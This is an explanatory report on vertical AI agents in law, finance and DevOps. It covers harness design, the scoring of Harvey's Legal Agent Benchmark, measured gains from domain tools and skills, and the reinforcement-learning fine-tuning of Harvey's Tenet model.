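# Specialised AI agents in law, finance and DevOps: domain training, restricted actions and errors

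## What is a vertical AI agent, and how is its work scored?

A vertical AI agent is software that uses a language model to do the work of one profession or industry, such as reviewing contracts, watching trades for market abuse or repairing a company's live computer systems. Businesses call a single industry a "vertical", and these agents are also called specialised agents. Vendors sell general agents for many kinds of work without adapting them to any one field. In the IBM explainer *What are vertical AI agents?*, McGrath and Downie attribute the advantage of specialised agents to the industry rules, compliance information and jargon that general models lack. Whether that advantage exists, and which part of the product provides it, matters to the firms that pay for it. Specialisation also matters for safety, because an agent with one job doesn't need most of the powers that a general agent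 has.

A language model alone takes in text and returns text. An agent, as the word is used here, is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until the task is done. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions, tools, documents and memory and carries out the actions. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why lawyers would want the loop. A model alone can invent citations, its knowledge stops at the end of its training, and it loses track in long work with many stages. In principle, database searches, stored notes and explicit plans address these weaknesses.

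### One task, step by step

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, published a set of test assignments called the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one assignment in detail. A buyer wants to acquire a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which give the other party new rights if the company is sold. A law firm partner asks for a memo that finds these clauses, assesses the risk to the deal and recommends next steps. The data room (the documents a seller opens to a buyer) holds eight material contracts and other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, that may or may not be relevant.

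In one possible run, the harness places the partner's instruction and a list of tools in the model's input. The model requests a file, and the harness adds its text to the input. After reading the obvious contracts, the model requests a search of the whole folder for related wording, because relevant clauses often appear under unhelpful headings. It finds that exclusive rights in the Pinnacle licence become non-exclusive after a change of control. It then runs a short script to add up the money at risk, writes the memo to a file, checks the draft against the instruction, corrects any problems and signals that it has finished.

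Those steps use all six actions that Harvey's team allowed in its first tests: read, search, execute, write, validate and edit. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports that most of the leading models took 56 to 64 turns per task in July 2026, and one took about 161.

In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) found that agents went back to check and revise a draft in only a minority of runs. Agents that did so completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks, on average, and agents that drafted without any review completed 1.2 points fewer. The best model at the time completed 7.1% of tasks, so these differences are not small. But they are correlations, and the strongest model also revised most visibly, so forcing a weaker model to check its work might help less.

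### The parts that can be specialised

Developers can fit an agent to a field in four places: the model's weights, the instructions and documents, the tools, and the permissions.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. To change them, a developer has to train the model further on material or tasks from the field, which is called domain fine-tuning. The other three parts do not change the model.

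Instructions and documents are text that the harness gives the model or lets it look up. In law they include statutes, earlier deals and a firm's playbook, which lists the contract terms the firm will accept, negotiate or refuse. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, built such a library of more than 2,300 entries, including 66 sets of deadline rules and the holiday calendars needed to count business days correctly. A lawyer can read and correct an entry, but nobody can do this with one of the model's weights.

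Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a case-law search or a calculator for filing deadlines. The model and a tool can split the work of a single edit. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes how, in Microsoft's legal product, the AI works out how a clause should change and Word applies the edit as a tracked change, which preserves the formatting.

Permissions determine which files, accounts and systems the agent can reach, and whether it can change them or only view them. Law firms already restrict people in a similar way. An "ethical wall", for example, keeps lawyers on one matter away from the files of a client with opposing interests. Tools and permissions together determine the agent's action set, which is everything it can cause to happen. An agent with a file editor and access to one folder can at worst ruin that folder, but with the same editor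 and an administrator's password it could do much more damage.

Geng and Liu divide the agent more finely, into model, harness, agent roles, knowledge, tools and "skills" (written procedures for a type of task), and they place access to sources and tools under the harness. They keep the layers separate so that a change in the score can be traced to its cause. If a developer swaps the model and rewrites the instructions at the same time, nobody can tell which change affected the score.

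The contents of the parts depend on the field. Legal agents find authorities, draft documents and review contracts. Microsoft's legal agent checks a contract clause by clause against a playbook, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Launches New Legal AI Agent in Word*. In finance, agents analyse company accounts, screen transactions for signs of money laundering and monitor orders and trades for market abuse. Liu and colleagues describe Co-Investigator AI, which splits anti-money-laundering work into planning, detection and validation, with a human overseeing the result.

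DevOps is the work of building and running live software, and agents there diagnose faults and sometimes repair them. The ITBench test shows reasonably well what diagnosis involves. In the version listed on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* page, an agent receives a snapshot of a failed system, reads the alerts, events and traces, and has to name the components responsible. A repair agent then restarts a service or undoes a release, so its mistakes take effect at once, while a mistake in a memo does no harm until somebody relies on it.

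### Vertical products on general models

McGrath and Downie define vertical agents as systems fine-tuned for an industry, although they later allow that a developer may instead connect a general model to a collection of documents. Harvey, the best-known legal product, took the second approach for years. Its founders began with early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's general model. Harvey (2025) then announced that it was adding general models from Anthropic and Google. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) defends this mix as a deliberate choice, because different models have different strengths. The company later presented its own legally trained model, Harvey Tenet, which is based on the openly downloadable Kimi K3.

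This history is why Harvey has been called a "ChatGPT wrapper". Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins reject that label in *Harvey's strategic evolution* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026), citing the company's work on security, its links to law firms' own systems and its separation of client matters. These are all specialisations of documents, tools and permissions. Roberts and Wilkins acknowledge that neither of them has used the product, and that they do not know whether such a company can keep its position as general models improve and their makers move into law.

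General AI companies now offer vertical products too. Ambrogi counts four legal offerings from them in five months of 2026: Anthropic's in May, Google's in August, OpenAI's in September and Microsoft's in October. Microsoft's has more than 20 legal skills. Anthropic's comes with plug-ins for practice areas such as employment law and privacy, as the ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* reported. OpenAI's, Astra for Law, uses an existing model. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, describes it as the general model GPT-6 Astra with a search index of American legal sources and a set of instructions for legal analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names Harvey among the companies that will be able to build on it, and Harvey is also a partner in Microsoft's product.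 A law firm could therefore buy a vertical product that runs on a vertical configuration of a general model. In such a market, asking whether "vertical" beats "general" makes little sense without specifying which of the four parts differ.

### How LAB grades a piece of work

Comparing such products requires a common test. In law, the most widely used one for long assignments is LAB. Harvey created it, so some caution is warranted, but the code and part of the data are public, as LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) noted, and outside companies run the private part. The first version had 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Harvey has since added more, including a set that *Recursa* (2026) describes as 250 tasks spread over the 9,288 files of a fictional law firm.

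Each task consists of an instruction averaging about fifty words, a folder of documents and one or more files that the agent must produce. The work is graded against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria that experts write for that task. LAB has more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) quotes one of the simple ones, "Executive Summary includes total contract value of $43.2 million". Others are harder, such as whether the Crestview memo reconciles the inconsistent definitions of change of control in different contracts.

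Human experts write the criteria, but a language model applies them. *RRSI* (2026) used a judge model that reads the finished document with one criterion at a time and returns a verdict on each. Harvey's current protocol uses two judge models from different companies and averages their results.

This produces two scores. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that the agent meets. The all-pass rate, LAB's headline figure, is the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the price of the deal or surface after closing. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a separate test, independently adopted all-pass grading.

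### Why 95% can mean 8%

The two rates can differ widely. If an agent had a chance *p* of meeting each of *n* criteria, and meeting some did not change its chance of meeting the others, its chance of meeting all of them would be *pⁿ*. With 50 criteria, a 95% chance on each would give an all-pass rate of about 8%, and a 99% chance would give about 61%.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 20 criteria | 50 criteria | 100 criteria |
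|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

To complete nine in ten of its 50-criterion tasks, an agent would need to meet each criterion about 99.8% of the time.

Real criteria are not independent. The 57 criteria in the Crestview task cover only nine legal issues, with four to nine criteria for each issue on its facts, severity, financial exposure and recommended action. An agent that overlooks an issue fails every criterion for it. Suppose an agent notices each issue 95% of the time and then handles everything about it correctly. Its criterion pass rate is still 95%, but its all-pass rate is 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63%. If all 57 criteria were independent, the all-pass rate would be 5%.

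Failures also occur together for other reasons. *RRSI* notes that a missing file fails every criterion attached to it. A wrong amount taken from one contract also makes the total wrong, and some tasks are harder than others. Geng and Liu found that five kinds of error (missing facts, wrong numbers and dates, misused legal rules, malformed documents and incomplete coverage) made up roughly two thirds of all failures, in much the same mix across all 24 practice areas.

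The published scores are consistent with this. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside run of LAB on 120 private tasks, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on November 19, meeting 96.3% of criteria and completing 27.1% of tasks. If each task had 60 criteria and failures were independent, it would have completed about 10%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of criteria and completed 16.3% of tasks, compared with about 4% under the same assumptions. Differences in rubric length explain a little of the gap. If half the tasks had 40 criteria and half had 80, the 10% estimate would rise to about 14%. Failures concentrated in the same tasks probably explain most of the rest.

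Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of the criteria, so with 60 criteria per task it misses about two. More than a quarter of its tasks have no misses, so the failed tasks average about three. A lawyer who receives a memo from a failed task gets about 57 sound points out of 60, and nothing in the memo shows which points are wrong or missing.

### Errors in the grading

When an answer must meet every criterion to pass, small grading errors add up. If a judge model had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, a flawless memo would pass a 57-criterion rubric only 56% of the time. *Legal Research Bench* checked its judge against attorneys before scoring anything, and LAB's short history suggests that such checks are worthwhile. Vals AI found and fixed a fault that kept the judges from seeing tracked changes in Word files, which had made it impossible to properly grade criteria about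 redlines (proposed changes marked in a contract's text). Harvey later removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks. If each was in a different task, no agent could have passed one task in seven. The rise from 7.1% in May to 27.1% in November therefore reflects both better models and a repaired test, and Vals AI warns against comparing its current scores even with its own earlier ones.

All-pass grading also gives every criterion the same weight, so a memo that fails only a formatting criterion scores zero, the same as a memo that misses a liability. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells a competing legal assistant and has its own benchmark to promote, makes the opposite complaint. It argues that pass-or-fail criteria can let bad work through, because a memo may name the right doctrine but misapply it, or cite a real case that does not support the point.

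Harvey seems to accept part of this. In its studies with legal professionals, hallucinations, meaning statements without support in fact or in the sources, strongly affected which documents lawyers preferred. A rubric lists what a good memo must contain, so it doesn't penalise an invention outside the list. Artificial Analysis now works with Harvey on a version of LAB that checks each document against its sources and gives no credit for a task with a material hallucination, however many criteria the work meets. Qwen 4 Max leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 21.3% to 16.3% on Vals AI's board, but trails it by 9.4% to 15.0% on the version with the hallucination check, where it has six times as many material hallucinations per task. Artificial Analysis also uses different judges, so the check may not explain the whole reversal.

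## How much do domain tools, documents and instructions add when the model stays the same?

Adding domain tools, documents and instructions to an unchanged model usually raises its score by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. The gain varies widely between models, and some strong models do worse with a specialised harness than with a plain one. Researchers measure the gain by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the domain material.

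### How a harness can help

A domain harness can supply sources that the model wasn't trained on, such as a firm's playbook or a table of filing deadlines. It can also keep irrelevant text out of the model's input, which matters because models tend to do worse as their input grows. Written procedures can set the order of work, such as reading every contract before drafting. Ordinary code can then check the draft, for example by listing every figure that isn't in any source document.

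Some of these additions work much better than others. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs that predict one column of a dataset, and changed only the help it received. Telling the model that it was a "data scientist" or an "engineer" made almost no difference. Instructions that followed an expert's workflow raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65 to 95 on one dataset and from 37 to 67 on another. On a set of Yelp star ratings, the score rose from 42 to at least 96, high enough to suggest that something in the data revealed the answer.

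Orogat and colleagues also tried a tool that described the data but gave no advice on method. It helped on one dataset, did little on two and lowered the score on another. They ran each configuration once, on an old and fairly weak model, so the exact figures don't mean much. But putting a job title in the prompt, the easiest kind of specialisation, did not help in these tests.

### A legal harness on 1,251 matters

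The largest test in law is of Parthenon, Geng and Liu's legal harness. It adds the library of legal knowledge described earlier, 14 tools and a written procedure for each matter to a general coding agent (either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code). Some tools help prepare the draft, for instance by searching a spreadsheet or listing the sections a type of document needs. Others compare every number and date in the finished draft with the sources. The procedures specify which checks the agent must run before it finishes.

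Geng and Liu ran four models on all 1,251 matters in LAB, with and without Parthenon, and kept the model and the coding agent the same within each pair of runs.

| Model and coding agent | Criteria met without Parthenon | Criteria met with it | Gain in points | Matters fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 68.2% | 82.0% | 13.8 | 14 → 42 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 79.8% | 89.9% | 10.2 | 47 → 137 |
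| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 82.8% | 90.2% | 7.4 | 148 → 150 |
| Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 77.8% | 6.2 | 14 → 38 |

The gains are large enough that GPT-5.4-mini with Parthenon met more criteria than the much more expensive GPT-5.5 did without it, at less than half the estimated cost per matter. But nearly half of GPT-5.4-mini's improvement came from a good general harness. The model met 56.5% of criteria when the researchers prompted it directly, 68.2% inside Codex, which contains nothing specific to law, and 82.0% with Parthenon.

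All-pass rates stayed low. The best pairing met every criterion on 150 matters, or 12%, and Sonnet 4.6 gained only two. Sonnet's missed criteria fell from about ten per matter to about six, but a single miss is enough to fail a matter. Geng and Liu found that the largest gains came on the matters that the plain agent had handled worst. Improving those memos raises the average score but rarely makes one complete.

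The agents' logs suggest that most of the improvement came from the checks and procedures. With Parthenon, GPT-5.5 made 16.5 tool or script calls per matter, up from almost none, while the amount it wrote barely changed and its documents became shorter. Adding text or computation helped less reliably. Geng and Liu gave GPT-5.4-mini a cached summary of each source document, and its scores did not improve. In the worst cases, the agent had relied on the summary instead of rereading the original. On ten hard matters, higher reasoning-effort settings sometimes improved the result and sometimes made it much worse.

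A law firm should expect smaller gains on unfamiliar work than the 6 to 14 points measured here, though nobody has measured how much smaller. Parthenon has 1,251 procedures, one for each matter in the benchmark, and it selects them by the matter's identifier. Geng and Liu took care to keep rubric text and answers out of the procedures, and an automated audit rewrote task-specific passages. But an agent wouldn't have a plan written in advance for a new matter, and Geng and Liu did not hold back any matters for the main test. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same point about hand-picked skills in general in *SkillBuffBench*. Whoever picked the skill has already decided which knowledge is relevant, and that is often the hardest part of the task.

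### Results on tasks held back for testing

Students at Stanford developed a legal harness for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and tested it on 188 LAB tasks they had held back, with 11,151 criteria. The harness classifies the assignment, ties each output to a source, makes the model record structured findings before it writes, and sends faulty parts back for repair. The model met 40.3% of criteria in LAB's plain harness and 69.1% in the legal one.

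The students also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding drafts for meeting criteria. The trained model met 67.5% of criteria in the plain harness, so training recovered nearly all of the gain. For a small model, then, a harness and training may improve results by similar amounts. Neither made the model usable, because no version completed a single task.

This was a course project on one small model, and its scoring favours the trained version. The same judge awarded points during training and graded the final test, so the model may have learned what scores well with that judge. The students' error margins of about half a point are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the criteria were independent, and criteria within a task tend to fail together.

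*Recursa*, by researchers at Alibaba, separates the harness from what an agent stores and learns. The tests use LAB's fictional law firm, where the agent must find answers among thousands of files. Recursa's general harness has the model write short Python programs to search and filter documents, and only selected results enter the model's input. Under the original rubrics, Qwen3.8-27B completed 35.2% of tasks in this harness, compared with 21.6% for a simpler agent using the same model in another company's published evaluation. The evaluation procedures also differed, so the harness may not account for all of the gap.

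The researchers then kept the harness and model fixed. They first let the agent explore the firm's files, map them and practise on tasks it made up. Next, the agent worked through 150 training tasks, received feedback and revised its own written skills. On 100 held-out tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 30% at the start, 33% after the mapping and practice, and 55% after the training tasks. The figures for Qwen3.8-Flash were 35%, 34% and 46%.

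In the DeepSeek runs, exploring the files cut the number of turns and the amount of text processed by roughly a fifth to a quarter, but barely changed how many tasks the agent completed. Feedback on real assignments had a much larger effect. One task asked for the firm's latest signed deal with a no-shop covenant, a seller's promise not to look for other buyers. At first, Qwen3.8-Flash accepted only clauses headed "No-Shop" and chose a deal from May 2025. After the training tasks, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", judged each clause by what it restricted, and found a deal from June.

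The 25-point gain for DeepSeek comes from the second version of the learned skills and probably overstates the benefit. The first version did better on the training tasks (51.3% against 48.7%) but completed only 48% of the test tasks, so a firm choosing between the two on training results would have picked the first version and gained 18 points. The Qwen gain is 11 tasks out of 100, and some of that could be luck.

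Feedback also seems to make self-written instructions useful. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own skills before starting a task, with no results to learn from. Those agents scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed confident instructions that were wrong. Recursa's agents also wrote their own skills, but they tested each edit and kept only edits that fixed failures without breaking anything else.

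### Fixed procedures and private rules

Domain material should help most when the right procedure can't be guessed. *SKILLS* (Brett, 2026) tested this on 37 telecom operations scenarios, such as investigating an order or ranking network faults. Each model had the same tools in both conditions, which differed only in whether the model received a document explaining the workflow and business rules. With the document, the seven model configurations scored between 5.4 and 18.9 points higher.

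Nine of the scenarios depend on rules that appear only in the document. One rule gives Platinum customers a weight of ten, Gold customers seven and Silver customers four when an agent ranks faults. Another excludes equipment that is down for planned maintenance. Nemotron 120B passed four of these nine scenarios without the document and seven with it. But two models did worse on network topology after receiving a long procedure for it. Brett ran each scenario once and refined the documents using results from the same scenarios, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

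In *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues also measured gains in finance and software when they gave agents skills written by people and kept the model and harness unchanged. The gains were 14.2 points on nine finance and economics tasks, 11.6 points on 16 software tasks, and 16.6 points on average across all 87 tasks. However, the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain for ordinary work is likely to be lower.

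If a procedure is completely fixed, a developer can also build it into the software around the model. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The system turns a flowchart of a business process into an agent that carries out the process. It splits the chart into steps and gives the model only the information needed for each one. The paper compares it with two general coding agents, Cline and Roo, which used the same underlying model and received the same charts and technical documents.

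The specialist system's agents made exactly the prescribed tool calls in 57.7% of runs, compared with 48.6% for Cline's and 38.1% for Roo's. Producing each agent also took over 95% less text processing. Borman and colleagues designed the ten flowcharts themselves and did not tune the general agents, which gives their system an advantage. They also acknowledge that fixed code could have executed these flowcharts. They chose agents for their flexibility, but agents that depart from a fixed procedure in about two in five runs are a poor substitute for code that always follows it.

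### Do stronger models absorb the gain?

A good enough model might open every file without a checklist. If so, a domain harness only makes up for weaknesses that the next general model will lack. Parthenon's headline results seem to support this for three of the four models, where the gain falls from 13.8 to 10.2 to 7.4 points as the plain agent's score rises. Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it was the second-weakest of the four and gained the least.

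In the Stanford project, the legal harness that added 29 points to Qwen3.5-9B's score lowered GPT-5.5's from 85.5% to 75.6%. Yet Parthenon raised the criterion score of the same GPT-5.5 by ten points. The design of the harnesses probably explains the difference. The Stanford students had tuned theirs around the small model through about 200 rounds of automated search, and it imposed fixed intermediate formats. Parthenon added tools and checks without changing how the coding agent worked.

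Results from *SkillsBench* allow a broader test, because Li and colleagues ran 15 models in one harness, OpenHands. Grouping those models by their score without skills gives these averages:

| Score without skills | Models | Average gain in points | Average share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 3 | 13.2 | 17% |
| 25% to 35% | 8 | 19.3 | 28% |
| Over 40% | 4 | 10.6 | 20% |

Models with mid-range scores without skills gained the most from them. Very weak models may be unable to follow a procedure, and strong ones need less of it. The strong group had less room to improve, but it also removed a smaller share of its failures than the middle group did. Still, the gain didn't shrink steadily as models got stronger. GPT-5.5 had the highest score without skills and gained 15.8 points, more than the other three models in the strong group.

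Studies of general harnesses, which contain no domain material, have equally mixed results. In tests on software bugs, *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that elaborate harnesses generally helped stronger models less, although the decline wasn't smooth in every model family. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found that the choice of harness mattered more for a strong model. MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every harness, while Claude Opus 4.7 did best in a minimal harness and worse in those with more features. In 24 synthetic tasks, *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found that a strict harness hurt a leading chat model but helped a leading reasoning model the most of the six models tested.

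Some kinds of structure do become useless. When Orogat and colleagues required a plan in a fixed format before each answer, weak models often got the format wrong, and Qwen-7B's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69.9% to 37.6%. Claude Opus 5 had no trouble with the format, but its accuracy didn't improve and it took 9 to 15 times as long.

Harvey has seen a similar split between strong models in legal work. Its *Tenet Research Preview* reports results on the corporate law part of APEX Agents, a test by Mercor. Mercor's standard setup gives models access to files through a set of structured tools, while Harvey's harness gives them a command line and direct access to the files. The same Kimi K3 model scored 58.8% in Mercor's setup and 67.5% in Harvey's. Fable 5 also gained, by 7.7%, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.2%. Harvey compared its own runs with scores that Mercor had published, so other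 differences may have affected the results. The stated change has nothing to do with law, so a buyer who saw only the Kimi result could easily mistake better file access for legal expertise.

Private information is harder for a general model to learn. Public training data won't include one telecom company's customer weights, or which department of a law firm handled a particular dispute. In Brett's tests, GLM-5 Turbo had the best score without the documents and gained only 5.4 points overall with them. On the nine scenarios that depended on unpublished rules, it went from five passes to eight. Its published scores by difficulty don't quite add up to its total, so the exact figures are uncertain. A stronger model may need fewer instructions on how to work, but someone still has to give it the firm's private facts and rules.

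The newest models have yet to be compared with and without these additions. Dong and colleagues have designed such a comparison for Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, in four harnesses, but have not yet published results. It will also test whether agents can find the right skill in an installed library, which is closer to how firms would use them. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria in Vals AI's November run of LAB, which is above the best Parthenon score, although the tasks and judges differ. A legal harness could add at most 3.7 points to that. But Gemini left 73% of the tasks incomplete, typically with only a few criteria missing, so a harness that reliably caught those last errors would still be very valuable. With Sonnet 4.6, Parthenon removed more than two fifths of the errors but completed only two more matters out of 1,251.

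## How does domain fine-tuning work, and what does it gain?

Domain fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas a harness does not. In developers' published figures, it has mostly raised legal and financial scores by about 5 to 15 points over the same model before training, which is similar to the gain from a good harness. Most of these figures come from companies that sell the trained models. General models have also overtaken specialised ones before, so a firm that pays for training has to consider how long the lead will last.

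### Early models for finance and law

Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT in March 2023. It trained the 50-billion-weight model from scratch on about 700 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly half of them from financial documents. BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than open general models of similar size. But OpenAI released GPT-4, a general-purpose model, in the same month, and researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan soon compared the two on public test sets. GPT-4 was well ahead at judging the sentiment of financial news and answering numerical questions about company reports.

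The first legal models were small. LEGAL-BERT, from 2020, was trained on legislation, court cases and contracts, and could sort or label text but not write a memo. SaulLM-7B, from 2024, is an open general model trained further on about 30 billion tokens of legal text, which avoided the cost of starting from scratch.

Harvey built its first custom model with OpenAI, which trained it on American case law. Lawyers who compared its answers with GPT-4's preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. But by mid-2025, according to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*, general reasoning models were beating the custom model on Harvey's own test, BigLaw Bench, and the company turned to workflows that combined several general models. Harvey similarly says in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that general models were improving so quickly that the next one soon matched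 any gain from extra training. The company thinks this has changed because open models such as Kimi K3 are now competitive, and it can train those itself.

### Three ways to change the weights

Developers call this further training of a finished model post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: supervised examples, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Developers of specialised models mostly use supervised examples and a looser version of this reinforcement learning, often after training the model on more text from the field.

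That reading stage is continued training on domain text. The model is given a contract or judgment and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total error. This teaches vocabulary, facts and typical wording, but a model that predicts the text of merger agreements well hasn't necessarily learned to review one.

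Supervised fine-tuning uses the same error measure on examples of finished work, such as an instruction followed by a good memo or by a complete record of an agent's steps. The examples can come from the model itself, as in Harvey's work on due diligence. A single diligence task can involve 80 million tokens of documents, far too many to read at once, so the harness let a main agent search the files with code and hand parts of the review to sub-agents. GLM-5.2, an open model, met 46.1% of criteria in this harness. After Harvey trained it on the runs in which it had covered the documents well, it met 60.1%, largely because it delegated more of the reading.

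Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The model therefore learns whatever the grader rewards. The method suits legal work because it is easier for a lawyer to list fifty things a memo must contain than to write a perfect memo for each of a thousand tasks.

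### The group-relative advantage

A raw score isn't enough for reinforcement learning. If a memo meets 88% of criteria, that may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Group-relative methods solve this by comparing each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. For attempt *i* in a group, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R* + ε)

where *R* is the reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model writes the same memo four times and a judge grades each version against 50 criteria. The mean reward is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.045.

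| Attempt | Criteria met | Reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.96 | +0.06 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 46 | 0.92 | +0.02 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 44 | 0.88 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 42 | 0.84 | −0.06 | −1.34 |

The training program raises the probability of the tokens in attempts 1 and 2 and lowers it for attempts 3 and 4. Attempt 3 is a decent memo, but the model becomes less likely to write it because attempts 1 and 2 were better. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so the two mistakes in attempt 1 also become slightly more likely. Over thousands of attempts, these accidental effects should largely cancel out.

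Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference between attempts into a large advantage. If three attempts meet 45 criteria and the fourth meets 46, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73. The best memo in the table gets less than that for a lead of two to six criteria. A single wrong verdict from the judge could produce that one-criterion difference. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

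### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey introduced Tenet as a research preview in August 2026. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* pointed out that Harvey, which is backed by OpenAI, built the model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot.

Harvey and its training partner Fireworks prepared about 1,750 task environments. These have the same structure as LAB tasks, and their rubrics contain 50 criteria on average. Harvey combined synthetic, public and expert-written material and used no customer data.

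At each training step, the model attempted eight tasks, eight times each. It worked in a closed workspace with tools to search, read and draft, and an attempt ended when it saved its finished documents. Another open model, Kimi 2.6, then graded the documents against the rubric. Harvey chose Kimi 2.6 for its balance of quality and cost after comparing several judges, including stronger and more expensive ones.

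The reward had three main parts: the fraction of criteria met, a term for the number of underlying legal issues solved, and a bonus for a perfect score. The issue term matters because several criteria often concern one issue, and a model could otherwise collect points for easy facts about every issue without resolving any of them. The bonus pushes the model towards LAB's headline measure. If four attempts meet 50, 49, 49 and 48 of 50 criteria, the two attempts with 49 have an advantage of zero without the bonus. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for the perfect attempt lowers their advantage to −0.45, so the model becomes less likely to repeat a near miss.

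Harvey also had the judge regrade nearly tied groups, which reduces the problem of magnified judge errors. Within a group, Harvey slightly favoured shorter documents, which should discourage a model from padding a memo with every fact that a criterion might mention.

Some attempts ran to more than 1,000 turns. Waiting for the slowest would have left chips idle, so the program kept generating new attempts while it updated the weights. The model therefore often learned from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. The training method, group sequence policy optimisation, corrects for this by comparing each attempt's probability under the new and old weights, averaged over the attempt's length. The program also limited the effect of tokens for which the two versions differed too much.

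Harvey fine-tuned Kimi K3 using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed. For each large weight matrix, LoRA trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to the large one. Harvey used adapters of rank 64. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of that rank has about 3% as many numbers as the original. Even so, the project used around 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months.

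### What Tenet gained

Fireworks AI reports that the model completed 19.7% of held-out LAB tasks after training, up from 10.8%, at almost the same cost per task ($5.92 against $5.62). Results on other tests also improved, but in several of them something besides the training changed.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, tasks completed | 10.8% | 19.7% | Vals AI ran Kimi K3; Harvey ran Tenet and added a finish tool |
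| LAB Contracts, tasks completed | 9.3% | 11.3% | None stated; only 50 tasks |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% | Mercor's harness for Kimi K3, Harvey's for Tenet |
| Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% | None stated |

LAB's held-out set has 120 tasks, so the number completed rose from about 13 to about 24. That gain is probably more than luck, though not by much. The finish tool, which lets an agent signal that its work is complete, may account for a little of it. Vals AI later added the same tool to its runs, made several other repairs, and scored the untrained Kimi K3 at 12.9%. If the increase in the untrained model's score came entirely from better software and a corrected test, training accounts for about seven of the nine points. On LAB Contracts, a two-point gain equals one task.

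The largest apparent gain, 15.2 points on APEX Agents, includes 8.7 points that Harvey's harness alone had added to the untrained Kimi K3's score, which leaves 6.5 for training. Redline Bench, which tests contract negotiation over several rounds, is probably the cleanest test of the four, because another legal company, Crosby, wrote it and Harvey ran Tenet in Crosby's standard harness. Tenet gained 6.2 points there without having seen the benchmark in training.

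Training did little for Tenet's textbook knowledge. Its score on the hard questions in PRBench, Scale AI's test of professional reasoning in law and finance, went from 36.0% to 36.8%, not a significant change. Harvey presents the stable results on knowledge tests as good news, since specialised training can damage a model's existing knowledge. The results also suggest that Tenet learned how to carry out a long assignment but not much new law.

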